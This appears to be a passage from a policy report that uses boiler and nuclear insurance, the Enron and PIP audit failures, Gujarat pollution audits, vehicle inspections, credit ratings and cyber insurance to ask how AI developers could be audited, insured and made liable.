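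Nationally, boiler explosions increased as factories kept adding boilers, and by the early 1900s, four decades after Hartford began work, there were several hundred a year. In March 1905, an explosion at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts adopted binding rules for boilers in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a construction code in 1915 that states and cities gradually wrote into law. Explosions became rare over the following decades.

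Insurers' inspections were only one of several causes of the later decline. Steelmakers produced better plate, welded drums replaced riveted seams, automatic controls shut off boilers that ran low on water, and many factories replaced their own steam engines with electric motors. Inspectors clearly found defects that owners had missed or ignored, but how much of the decline they caused is unknown, because national totals combine the effects of inspections, the codes and these other changes.

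The insurers' engineers helped write the codes. This served the insurers' interests because a legal standard also bound the customers of laxer rivals. The laws also brought them business, since many states accept a report from an insurer's licensed inspector instead of sending their own. Hartford still employs more than 1,200 engineers, inspectors and technicians, about half its workforce.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

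Nuclear insurers began without any accidents to learn from. In 1954 a General Electric manager warned Congress that damage from a reactor accident could exceed the assets of any contractor or insurance company. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated the industry, gave ten insurance executives security clearances to study its reactors. They reported in 1955 that a catastrophe was unlikely but would be more serious than anything known in industry.

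American insurers had never offered more than $15 million of cover to any other industry. They raised about $60 million for each nuclear site by forming pools, in which each company took a small share of every policy (at least $25,000). According to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*, the Atomic Energy Commission estimated in 1957 that a worst-case accident near a major city would cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 serious injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The private cover equalled less than 1% of that property damage.

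The insurers had good reasons to stop there. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that car insurers can predict claims from a large, stable pool of drivers. Nuclear insurers had only a few reactors, no significant history of losses and a worst case without precedent. They set their prices by judgement and still do.

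Reactor manufacturers and some utilities wanted the government to cover the rest. But Consolidated Edison of New York said it would build a reactor anyway, and a panel advising Congress called federal insurance a threat to private enterprise. Representative Chet Holifield complained that companies that had campaigned for private nuclear power had become "a little coy". The insurers took no position on government cover but insisted that strict safety standards remain a condition of every reactor licence.

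The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the nuclear industry's total liability for one accident to $560 million, made up of $60 million in private insurance and $500 million from the government. A 1975 amendment began replacing the government's share with a promise by reactor operators to pay for each other's accidents. Congressional Research Service (2025) calls this second layer self-insurance by the industry. By November 1982, there were enough large reactors for the promise to replace the federal money entirely.

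| Layer | Who pays | Amount in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurance pool, from the site's own policy | $500 million |
| Second | All operators, after the accident | About $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion |
| Surcharge | All operators, if the court finds the first two layers may not be enough | About $7.9 million for each reactor, or $0.75 billion |
| Beyond that | Nobody automatically; Congress must consider further relief | Open |

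The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total available for a nuclear accident at more than $16 billion. Little of that money comes from insurers. In 2019, American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that writes all US nuclear liability policies, passed 27% of its risk to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities. That left other insurers carrying about $328 million of each site's $450 million policy, or 2.4% of the $13.4 billion available for an accident at the time.

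Private capacity has not grown in real terms either. Arceneaux and colleagues convert the pool's limits into 2019 dollars, and on that measure the $60 million of 1957 was worth $546 million, more than the $450 million on offer in 2019. More than sixty years of safe operation did not persuade insurers to risk more on a single site, although the second layer also took away much of the need. To the pool's credit, it did not run away. It raised its limit from $140 million to $160 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and kept selling through the mid-1980s, when many businesses could hardly buy liability cover at any price. (Much of this account comes from the pool itself, which supplied material for the report.)

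The nuclear insurance pool regularly sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and gives operators its recommendations. Its premiums are a less precise way to encourage safety, because they usually depend most on a reactor's size and location, which the operator can't change cheaply. They also reflect operating history, including radioactive releases and the plant's record with the regulator. But the average premium for a site with one reactor is only about $1.1 million a year, or 0.22% of the coverage limit. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6–10% of the limit for catastrophic AI cover, a rate roughly 27 to 45 times as high.

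Operators can also get much of the premium back. The pool puts about three quarters of it in a reserve and, ten years later, refunds part of that reserve depending on the whole industry's claims. Each operator therefore gains a little when other operators avoid claims. The pool had returned $782 million by 2018.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island gave nuclear utilities a much stronger reason to care about safety across the industry, because another accident at any plant might have turned the public against all the utilities. Part of a reactor core melted, and the insurance pool advanced living expenses to evacuated families, eventually paying about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The clean-up cost $973 million and took about 12 years. Later in 1979 the utilities founded and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and share good practice.

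INPO could see more than an outside insurer because its members ran the same kind of plant. It could also put pressure on them, because a utility that quit INPO would risk losing insurance it needs to keep its licence. After the accident, the NRC required every licensee to carry onsite property insurance, now at least $1.06 billion per site. Only NEIL currently sells it, and NEIL's members have to belong to INPO. NEIL is therefore a real gatekeeper, but its power depends on a government requirement.

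*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recounts how a utility ignored INPO's warnings until INPO took the exceptional step of sharing them with the utility's board and the NRC. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The story comes from the scholar Joseph Rees, who found INPO very effective. The United States has had no accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979, but the NRC also tightened its rules after that year, and utilities had a commercial reason to prevent breakdowns because an idle plant earns nothing.

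The payment system has never faced a large catastrophe. Claims from Three Mile Island stayed within the first layer, so the operators have never had to pay for each other. The 2011 Fukushima accident caused more than $200 billion in damage, over twelve times the total available under the American system. The operators' payments would also arrive slowly, because the 2020 rules cap each reactor's bill at $20.5 million a year. At a 2002 U.S. Senate hearing, a speaker asked how Congress could be sure that companies would have the money when payment was due (*Senate Hearing 107-666*).

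Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers generally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, but afterwards many excluded it. Several companies left the pool that insures nuclear plants because its policies covered terrorism, and the pool cut its terrorism cover to a single limit shared by all its customers. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and has the government reimburse insurers for most losses above a deductible. Cover returned, and the pool restored separate limits, though it would probably have to go back to a shared limit if the programme ended. The government charges insurers nothing in advance for this protection, so the programme does little to reward building owners for reducing their risk.

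### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, a Houston energy trader, paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. The public could see these figures because an SEC rule required companies to disclose the fees. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC, had wanted to ban audit firms from selling many consulting services to their audit clients, but he settled mostly for disclosure after several large firms, including Andersen, lobbied against him.

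Andersen, Enron's auditor, knew a good deal about what was wrong at the company. In February 2001 its accountants met to discuss Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, who was earning money from a partnership that did business with Enron. According to an archived Fox News report on the congressional investigation (2015), they talked about his conflicts of interest, estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and decided that the risks could be managed. When Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting expert, objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Andersen kept Enron as a client even after an Enron employee, Sherron Watkins, brought it her own concerns in August.

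On October 16, 2001, Enron announced a $618 million quarterly loss and told analysts that it would cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. The SEC opened an inquiry the next day. Staff at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, destroyed documents, Enron went bankrupt in December, and a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002. The firm then gave up its US audit licences, as The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* recounts, and its rivals bought most of its practice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business.

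The Enron case fits poorly with the theory that large audit firms are more honest because they have more to lose. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion a year. Even if Enron paid $100 million a year in fees, it was worth keeping as a client only if the chance that it would destroy the firm was well below 1% a year. But Enron was the Houston partners' most important client and their careers depended on it, while most of the loss from a scandal would fall on some 85,000 colleagues elsewhere. Similarly, an AI audit firm could have a strong reason to protect its reputation and still employ a partner whose bonus depends on one developer.

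Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The Act dealt with several of the faults in turn:

- It banned audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit.
- It gave the hiring and supervision of the auditor to a committee of independent directors, and made the lead partner rotate off the account every five years.
- It created the PCAOB, whose inspections replaced a system that relied largely on audit firms reviewing one another.
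- It protected employees who report fraud and set prison terms of up to 20 years for destroying evidence.

The Act left companies paying for their own audits, however, and added to what they had to buy. Section 404 requires managers to assess the controls that keep their accounts reliable, and an auditor must give a separate opinion on that assessment. Congress later exempted many smaller companies because of the cost. Larger ones pay auditors for this work every year, under a law prompted by an auditor's failure. This fits Partnoy's idea of a "regulatory licence" quite well, although reviewing controls can also uncover problems before they affect the accounts.

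It is hard to say whether the reforms reduced fraud. Companies corrected their past accounts increasingly often until about 2006, and then less often. The rise may have come from stricter auditors finding old errors. Andersen's collapse also reduced the number of large audit firms from five to four, which made it harder to consider prosecuting another. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to helping clients evade tax, prosecutors let it pay $456 million and avoid a trial. A government that relies on only a few AI auditors could also find it hard to prosecute one of them.

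### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

Andersen's auditors stayed on after seeing the problem at their client, whereas the certifier for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, failed to detect the problem there. European law required an approved private company, called a notified body, to check the manufacturer's quality system. PIP chose and hired its own notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) explains in its account of the litigation.

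The French breast implant maker PIP passed its certifier's checks while filling many implants with cheap industrial silicone. The certifier announced its audits in advance, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the evidence. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, when hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. The company became insolvent, so patients sought compensation from the certifier.

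Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that the company wasn't using the approved silicone. A court in Frankenthal dismissed her claim in 2013 and an appeal court agreed, according to the law firm CMS (2017). But the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that the commercial court in Toulon, France, held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it.

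In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union told Germany's highest civil court what the law required of a medical device certifier, known as a notified body. The certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. If it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all necessary steps. The court added that certification exists to protect patients, but left each country to decide when a certifier that fails in its duties must compensate them.

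Because the law requires a certifier to investigate further when it finds evidence of a problem, certifiers have an incentive to look at less. National courts also continued to disagree. The German court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, while the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. For more than a decade after the fraud came to light, TÜV Rheinland could not be sure what liability it faced.

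The EU changed its rules on inspections before it had settled its rule on liability. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires unannounced audits at least once every five years and closer government supervision of notified bodies. Some members of the European Parliament had wanted a public agency to approve high-risk implants, as one does in the United States. Device makers opposed that, and they still choose and pay the notified bodies that certify their products.

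An AI developer that knows when an evaluator is coming, and chooses which model and records the evaluator sees, has the same advantage PIP had. Making the evaluator more independent would not remove that advantage.

### Trout's case for the nuclear model in AI

Trout's 2024 paper, which he wrote as an independent researcher, argues that AI law should borrow from Price-Anderson. The proposal covers "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the size of the damage, the kind of technical failure, the use of weapons of mass destruction or harm to critical infrastructure. For these events the developer's liability would be:

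- strict, so that victims need not prove negligence;
- exclusive, so that nobody else in the supply chain can be sued;
- limited to a fixed sum, with compulsory insurance.

Trout argues that a legal cap on developers' liability would leave victims better off if it were set well above a company's assets and matched by insurance, because bankruptcy already limits what the company can pay. He thinks raising the cap much beyond about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. Compulsory insurance would also counter the winner's curse, in which the companies that push hardest into a risky market tend to be those that most underestimate the risk. Premiums would make them pay upfront for the risk they underestimate.

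Trout also expects insurers of such risks to behave better than ordinary ones. A single pool selling compulsory cover would have no rivals to copy its safety research or take its customers, so it could afford to model risks, inspect developers and lobby for stricter rules. The nuclear insurers' demand for strict licensing in 1955 supports his point about lobbying. He doesn't claim that insurance can replace regulation.

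Critics of the nuclear analogy, cited in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), argue that nuclear weapons involve central control, clear physical limits and distinct catastrophic events, none of which apply to AI. The paper responds that the right comparison is with civilian power stations, although it concedes that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophe are less clear. That comparison is also limited, because a reactor stays in one place and its insurers can count the people who live nearby, whereas a model can run in thousands of places at once, and the developer can't recall it if its weights are public.

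Defining the insured event would be harder too. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident". Even the nuclear definitions have caused trouble. Price-Anderson reserves its strictest liability for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and the NRC decided that Three Mile Island, the worst accident in American nuclear power history, was not one. Courts still disagree about how much contamination counts as damage to property. Insurers would have far more room to dispute whether a model "materially contributed" to a cyberattack.

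*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also concludes from nuclear history that private insurance alone cannot cover losses on this scale. Trout later estimated that insurers would offer little more than $500 million of catastrophic AI cover, which is the current nuclear limit for one site. The rest of the nuclear money, the second layer, is spread across 95 reactors. If there were six frontier developers, each would have to promise $2.5 billion to match that layer, and about $33 billion to reach a total of $200 billion. The largest technology companies could pay the smaller sum, but a start-up might not be able to, and a disaster that frightened investors away from AI would hurt all six just as their payments came due.

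The cap could also end up much too low. Trout wants it well above what a developer could pay, but Congress set the 1957 nuclear cap by taking the amount of coverage insurers would sell and adding a round sum. If lawmakers did the same for AI and settled on $16 billion, a company such as Alphabet, with hundreds of billions in assets, would face less liability than it does now. Foreign law may also require too little. China's nuclear operators must have only $48 million available for an accident, and a similarly low requirement for AI would matter more to Americans because a foreign model, unlike most foreign reactors, could harm them at any distance.

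Exclusive liability for AI developers has a drawback, which is that it would free cloud providers and the businesses that deploy a model from liability for a catastrophe. Cloud providers already have little financial reason to refuse a large customer, and this would remove one of the few that the law could give them. Exclusive liability suits a reactor because the operator controls nearly everything that affects safety, and Trout argues that developers will likewise be best placed to prevent harm as models become more autonomous.

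INPO may be the part of the nuclear model most worth copying, but it is also the hardest to reproduce. American utilities of the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so a manager could show a neighbouring utility how to run a plant more safely without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same users and guard their methods from each other. Trout attributes INPO's success to peer pressure, fragile public trust and a constant threat of regulation, and suggests that lawmakers could strengthen these conditions in AI. The threat of regulation was credible in nuclear power because nobody could run a reactor without a federal licence. Congress had set up licensing for private reactors in 1954, three years before it capped their liability. California's SB 53 does not require AI developers to hold a licence, so an AI version of INPO would not be backed by one.

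## Experiments and statistics on paid inspectors and cyber insurance

Boiler explosions became rare for several reasons at once, so nobody can say how much insurers contributed. An experiment avoids that problem by changing the rules for some companies and not for others. Economists have run one on private pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, and it is probably the best available evidence on whether auditors' pay affects what they report.

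### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to send a yearly audit to the state's pollution control board. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. The High Court of Gujarat, which created the system, foresaw the conflict of interest. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, and let the board strike off auditors who filed false reports.

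These safeguards didn't work. In interviews for *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), both plants and auditors said that an audit report could cost as little as $200–300. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

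The researchers and the board then ran an experiment on all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the board's Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They picked 233 plants at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
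- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old rules, where the auditors didn't expect them to come. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys), including 73% that were at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be compliant.

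The new rules cut these false reports by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, where the engineers found 14%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more pollution under the new rules, when the plant no longer hired them and someone might check their work. So the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

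About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits the board's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

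The result for emissions is less robust than the one for honesty. It depends heavily on a few plants with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

Honest audits also reached a regulator willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of these plants. An honest report on an AI developer would probably have less effect if the worst legal consequence were a fine as small as the one in California's SB 53.

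### Separating the four rules

Every plant in the treatment group got the whole package of rules, so the experiment can't show how much each rule contributed. The sample was too small to test the rules one at a time, and the researchers doubted that some of them would work alone. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent readings if no one re-checked them. Even with re-checks, plants could look for auditors with a reputation for leniency unless auditors were assigned at random. An auditor assigned at random would still have reason to skip measurements if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking them.

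Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. The other plants showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, although something else could have changed between the two years. Tentative evidence suggests that the re-checks helped too. Auditors with a recently re-checked client reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, presumably because they realised that engineers might re-check those plants as well.

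The old system had two safeguards that reformers often propose: a limit on how long an auditor may keep a client and a threat to remove dishonest auditors. More than a quarter of readings were still false. An AI law that required developers to change auditors every three years, but let them choose and pay the next one, would be more like Gujarat's old rules than its new ones.

Italy later tried random assignment on a national scale, without the other measures in the package. Mayors used to choose the accountants who review their towns' budgets. An August 2011 law replaced that choice with a lottery, which took effect in each town when its auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) uses this staggered timing to compare towns that switched early with towns that were still waiting.

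After the reform, the share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to below 1%, and the share who had the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to about 1%. Towns with a randomly chosen auditor increased their debt repayments by 9% and their net budget surplus by 8%, mostly by collecting more property tax rather than cutting spending. The gains were concentrated in towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away, and were larger where the old auditor had lived in the town.

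Vannutelli measured the health of town budgets rather than the accuracy of audit reports, and Italian auditors advise towns as well as check them. Still, the study makes it less likely that Gujarat's result was peculiar to one state or one small trial. Such a reform can also be partly reversed, as happened in December 2019, when large municipalities persuaded the national government to let them choose the heads of their audit committees again.

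A lottery works best when there are many competent auditors to draw from. Almost 14,000 new auditors joined the Italian pool after the reform, and 42 audit firms took part in Gujarat in the first year. If only four firms could test a frontier model, a developer would have a one in four chance of drawing the one it would have picked anyway. A random draw may also assign an auditor with the wrong expertise. An earlier summary of Vannutelli's results reported that the effects grew with the auditor's expertise. Expertise would matter more for testing biological risks than for checking a town's accounts.

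### Competition among vehicle inspectors

In New York State's vehicle testing, by contrast, customers can choose from thousands of inspectors. The state licenses private garages to check that cars' emission controls work, and it fixes the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages therefore can't compete on price, but they can still attract drivers by passing their cars.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Cars passed about 93% of the tests. Each additional rival within a fifth of a mile was associated with a pass rate 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points higher. Since only 7% of cars fail, that increase amounts to passing roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival appears to have about three times the average effect.

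Nobody went back to re-test the cars, so the fraud is an inference from the pass rates. Garages in crowded areas might simply see better cars, or be better at repairing them. But several further results fit leniency better than these explanations:

- Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a utility's vans, did not pass more of them when they had more neighbours.
- Each rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points for cars built in 2000 or earlier, but by almost nothing for newer ones. The rules let older cars take the test with more of their computer's self-checks incomplete, which made it easier to hide a fault.
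- Newly opened garages, which most needed customers, responded more strongly to rivals than established ones did.

The garages' motive was future repair work. A driver might spend $2,000 a year on servicing, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. An audit firm that also sells consulting has much the same incentive. The difference between older and newer cars suggests that competition does the most damage where inspectors have the most discretion. Evaluators who test AI systems for dangerous capabilities currently have a great deal of discretion, including over which prompts to try and when to stop.

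Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that tightening vehicle emission limits may not help much if inspectors can manipulate the test results. When a state adopted stricter limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed straight away.

One remedy is to stop inspectors from selling repairs. Sweden did this when it opened its inspection market to private companies, which can set their own prices but may only inspect cars. *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (Habte and Holm, 2022) examined 22.5 million Swedish inspections from 2010 to 2015 and still found higher pass rates where stations had more competitors. The version of the study in Habte's doctoral thesis, *Essays on competition and consumer choice* (2018), estimates that one more competitor raises the pass rate by 0.43 to 0.86 percentage points.

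This is several times the New York figure, although the two studies define a local market differently and aren't directly comparable. Companies may open stations where cars are in better condition, so the Swedish study used local population to predict the number of stations. This works only if population doesn't affect pass rates in any other way, which is hard to be sure of. Still, there is no sign that the ban on repairs solved the problem, and the owners of stations that sell only inspections still want customers to come back.

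Competition did bring Swedish drivers some benefits. Habte found that inspection stations with more rivals stayed open longer. They were also more likely to give customers the pass they wanted.

### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

Credit rating agencies resemble AI evaluators more closely than garages do, because their mistakes can take years to show. An agency grades how likely a company is to repay its debts, and the company usually pays for the grade. Many pension funds and other investors are allowed to hold only bonds with an "investment-grade" rating, so a poor grade can shut a company out of much of the bond market. Partnoy calls this kind of power a "regulatory licence".

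Investors used to pay for credit ratings. In the early 1970s, the agencies switched to charging the companies they rated, around the time that cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share a rating without paying for it. Anyone hoping to fund AI safety ratings by selling them to readers would face a worse version of the same problem.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated credit ratings until a third agency, Fitch, began to grow in the 1990s. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to study how the two older agencies reacted in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011). They calculated Fitch's market share from about 1.1 million bond ratings and compared it with nearly 20,000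 yearly ratings of companies between 1995 and 2006.

The older agencies' ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a rating one step higher for about one company in five. Comparing each company only with itself over time lowered the estimate to about one in nine and made it less certain. Investors could also infer less about bond yields from the ratings.

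The most striking result is that S&P's ratings predicted defaults less well where Fitch had a large share. If ratings are good, companies with poor ones should default much more often than companies with good ones. Where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share. These figures come from one version of the model, so their exact sizes are somewhat uncertain.

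Becker and Milbourn suggest that a rating agency gives honest ratings because its reputation will bring it profitable business later. Competition reduces those later profits, so the agency has less to lose from a scandal. This is a particular problem for bond ratings because a bond may not mature for ten or twenty years, and a bad rating can go unnoticed for much of that time.

Later studies don't all agree. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined Fitch's growth and found no relation between its market share and the level of ratings after accounting for hidden differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had also tried to rule out such differences, so the dispute is over whether their controls were adequate. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that S&P and Moody's ratings were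 higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. The statistical evidence for inflated credit ratings is therefore weaker than that for lenient car inspections, where two very large studies in different countries support the same conclusion.

Competition can also improve private judgements. Becker and Milbourn mention a study that found that ratings of insurance companies improved when S&P entered the market as a rival to A.M. Best. They also cite evidence that competition improves stock analysts' forecasts. Investors pay for those forecasts, if indirectly, and soon learn whether they were right. AI audits are more like bond ratings, because the developer usually pays and an error may stay hidden for years.

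The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made rating agencies more liable for mistakes by exposing them to more lawsuits and penalties. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that agencies then issued lower ratings and more false warnings, and that their downgrades gave investors less information. The agencies seem to have protected themselves instead of becoming more accurate. An AI auditor who could be sued for missing a danger, but never for a false alarm, might likewise call every model risky, which would not help anyone tell dangerous models from safe ones. Gujarat's bonus was better designed in this respect because it rewarded readings that matched an independent measurement.

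### Cyber insurance and the ransomware losses

Insurers know less directly about a client's conduct than auditors do, and cyber insurance is the best example of how they handle a digital risk. Cyber policies cover losses from hacking, data theft and computer failures. When insurers began selling them, they had little loss data and the technology kept changing, as with AI.

For years insurers asked applicants many questions about security but made limited use of the answers. In 2019 Sasha Romanosky and colleagues published a study of more than 200 cyber policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators. On application forms, insurers asked what data a company held and how it protected that data. But many pricing formulas started from the company's revenue or assets and its industry, and some did not include security.

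Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them, made this approach expensive. According to Fitch Ratings, claims and related legal costs on stand-alone cyber policies in the United States consumed 73% of premiums in 2020, up from an average of 42% over the previous five years. Insurers responded by raising prices and deductibles and reducing how much they would pay for ransomware. The insurance broker Marsh reported that American cyber insurance prices in the last quarter of 2021 were 130% higher than a year earlier.

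Insurers also started turning companies away. Applicants increasingly had to show that they used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at log-in), kept protected backups and ran software that detects intruders on individual computers. Companies that needed cover to satisfy a lender or a large customer had little choice but to comply. For a while, cyber insurers were gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense. They took on this role because they were losing money, and no new law required it.

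Cyber insurers still relied heavily on what applicants told them. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued a client, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, but Travelers said this protected only its firewall and not its servers. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, which saved Travelers from paying the claim but did nothing to prevent the attack. A surprise check beforehand, like those in Gujarat, might have prevented it.

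The insurers' finances soon recovered, and from 2022 to 2024 claims were less than half of American cyber premiums. Most of the improvement could have come from higher prices rather than the new requirements. If an insurer doubles its prices and its clients' losses stay the same, claims fall from 73% of premiums to 36.5%. The war in Ukraine also disrupted some ransomware gangs in 2022. Payments to such gangs then rose to more than $1 billion in 2023, a record at the time, according to the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis.

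Insurance prices nevertheless began to fall in 2023, as more insurers competed for what was again a profitable business. Schwarcz and Wolff's worry about clients moving to insurers that ask fewer questions is most serious in such a market, because it is harder for an insurer to be strict when its rivals are looking for customers than when they are cautious too.

The better evidence on prevention compares clients with each other. In 2023 Marsh McLennan, Marsh's parent company, matched clients' answers about their security with their later claims. Companies that hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were more than five times less likely to suffer a successful attack than those that didn't. Insurers had made multi-factor authentication one of their firmest demands, but even companies that used it for all remote access and all sensitive data were only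 about 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack.

Coalition, an insurer that also scans its clients' systems from outside, published similar comparisons in 2024. Clients with a certain type of Cisco security device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim as those without one. The finding is useful because Coalition could detect the device and warn the client without relying on a questionnaire.

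These companies have an interest in the results, since Marsh McLennan earns money from arranging insurance and advising on risk, and Coalition sells security services along with its policies. Both decide what to publish, and outsiders can't examine the underlying claims. The comparisons also can't separate the effect of a safeguard from other traits of the companies that adopt it. A company that hardens its computers probably has good staff and a sensible budget, and might have had fewer attacks anyway. A trial like the one in Gujarat could settle this, but no insurer seems to have published one.

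Independent researchers have mostly been more sceptical than insurers that cyber insurance improves security. In her 2022 book *Cyberinsurance Policy*, Josephine Wolff found little sign that insurers had made their customers more secure. She attributed much of this to a shortage of reliable data about attacks and about which protections work. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, concluded in 2021 that insurance had done less for security than policymakers had hoped.

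RUSI's second report, in 2023, was somewhat more positive. Its researchers thought ransomware losses had led insurers to demand better security, and they found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay a ransom. They saw the most promise in insurers' control over what happens after an attack, since insurers often choose the lawyers, negotiators and technicians who help the victim. But they thought insurers could do more to ensure that clients paid ransoms only as a last resort.

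Cyber insurers have yet to face a loss large enough to threaten the whole market. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Parametrix, a firm that models such failures for insurers, estimated that it cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10–20%. Low coverage limits and waiting periods reduced insurers' losses, which also weakened their incentive to prevent failures that affect many policyholders at once.

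### From frequent harms to rare ones

Cyber insurers can learn because they see many claims. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, and half of them use a particular safeguard. If 1% of the clients with the safeguard and 2% of those without it make a claim in a year, the insurer sees 50 claims from the first group and 100 from the second. After one year, it has good reason to investigate the safeguard. Insurers can learn this way about chatbot errors and other everyday AI losses, but catastrophes are too rare for such comparisons.

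The lessons about honest reporting are easier to apply because an auditor's honesty can be checked without waiting for a disaster. The engineers in Gujarat did this by repeating the auditors' measurements. A public body could do the same with AI by having a second team re-run a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model, without telling the evaluator which ones. It could also pay evaluators from a common fund and give more work to those whose results the second team confirmed.

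Random assignment would also ease a conflict over how many evaluators there should be. It needs a large pool of evaluators, but the inspection studies suggest that inspectors become lenient when many of them compete. New York's garages were lenient because drivers could go elsewhere, so if developers couldn't choose their evaluators, having more of them would no longer add to the pressure to be lenient.

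The harder problem is that a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon measures danger only indirectly. In Gujarat, the engineers measured the pollution itself, and credit ratings can eventually be checked against actual defaults. Two honest teams of evaluators could agree on a reassuring score and both be wrong because neither thought of the method a determined attacker would use. Paying evaluators to match each other could make this worse by discouraging them from trying something unusual. An evaluator who finds a danger that the second team missed should therefore earn more, provided that others can reproduce the finding.

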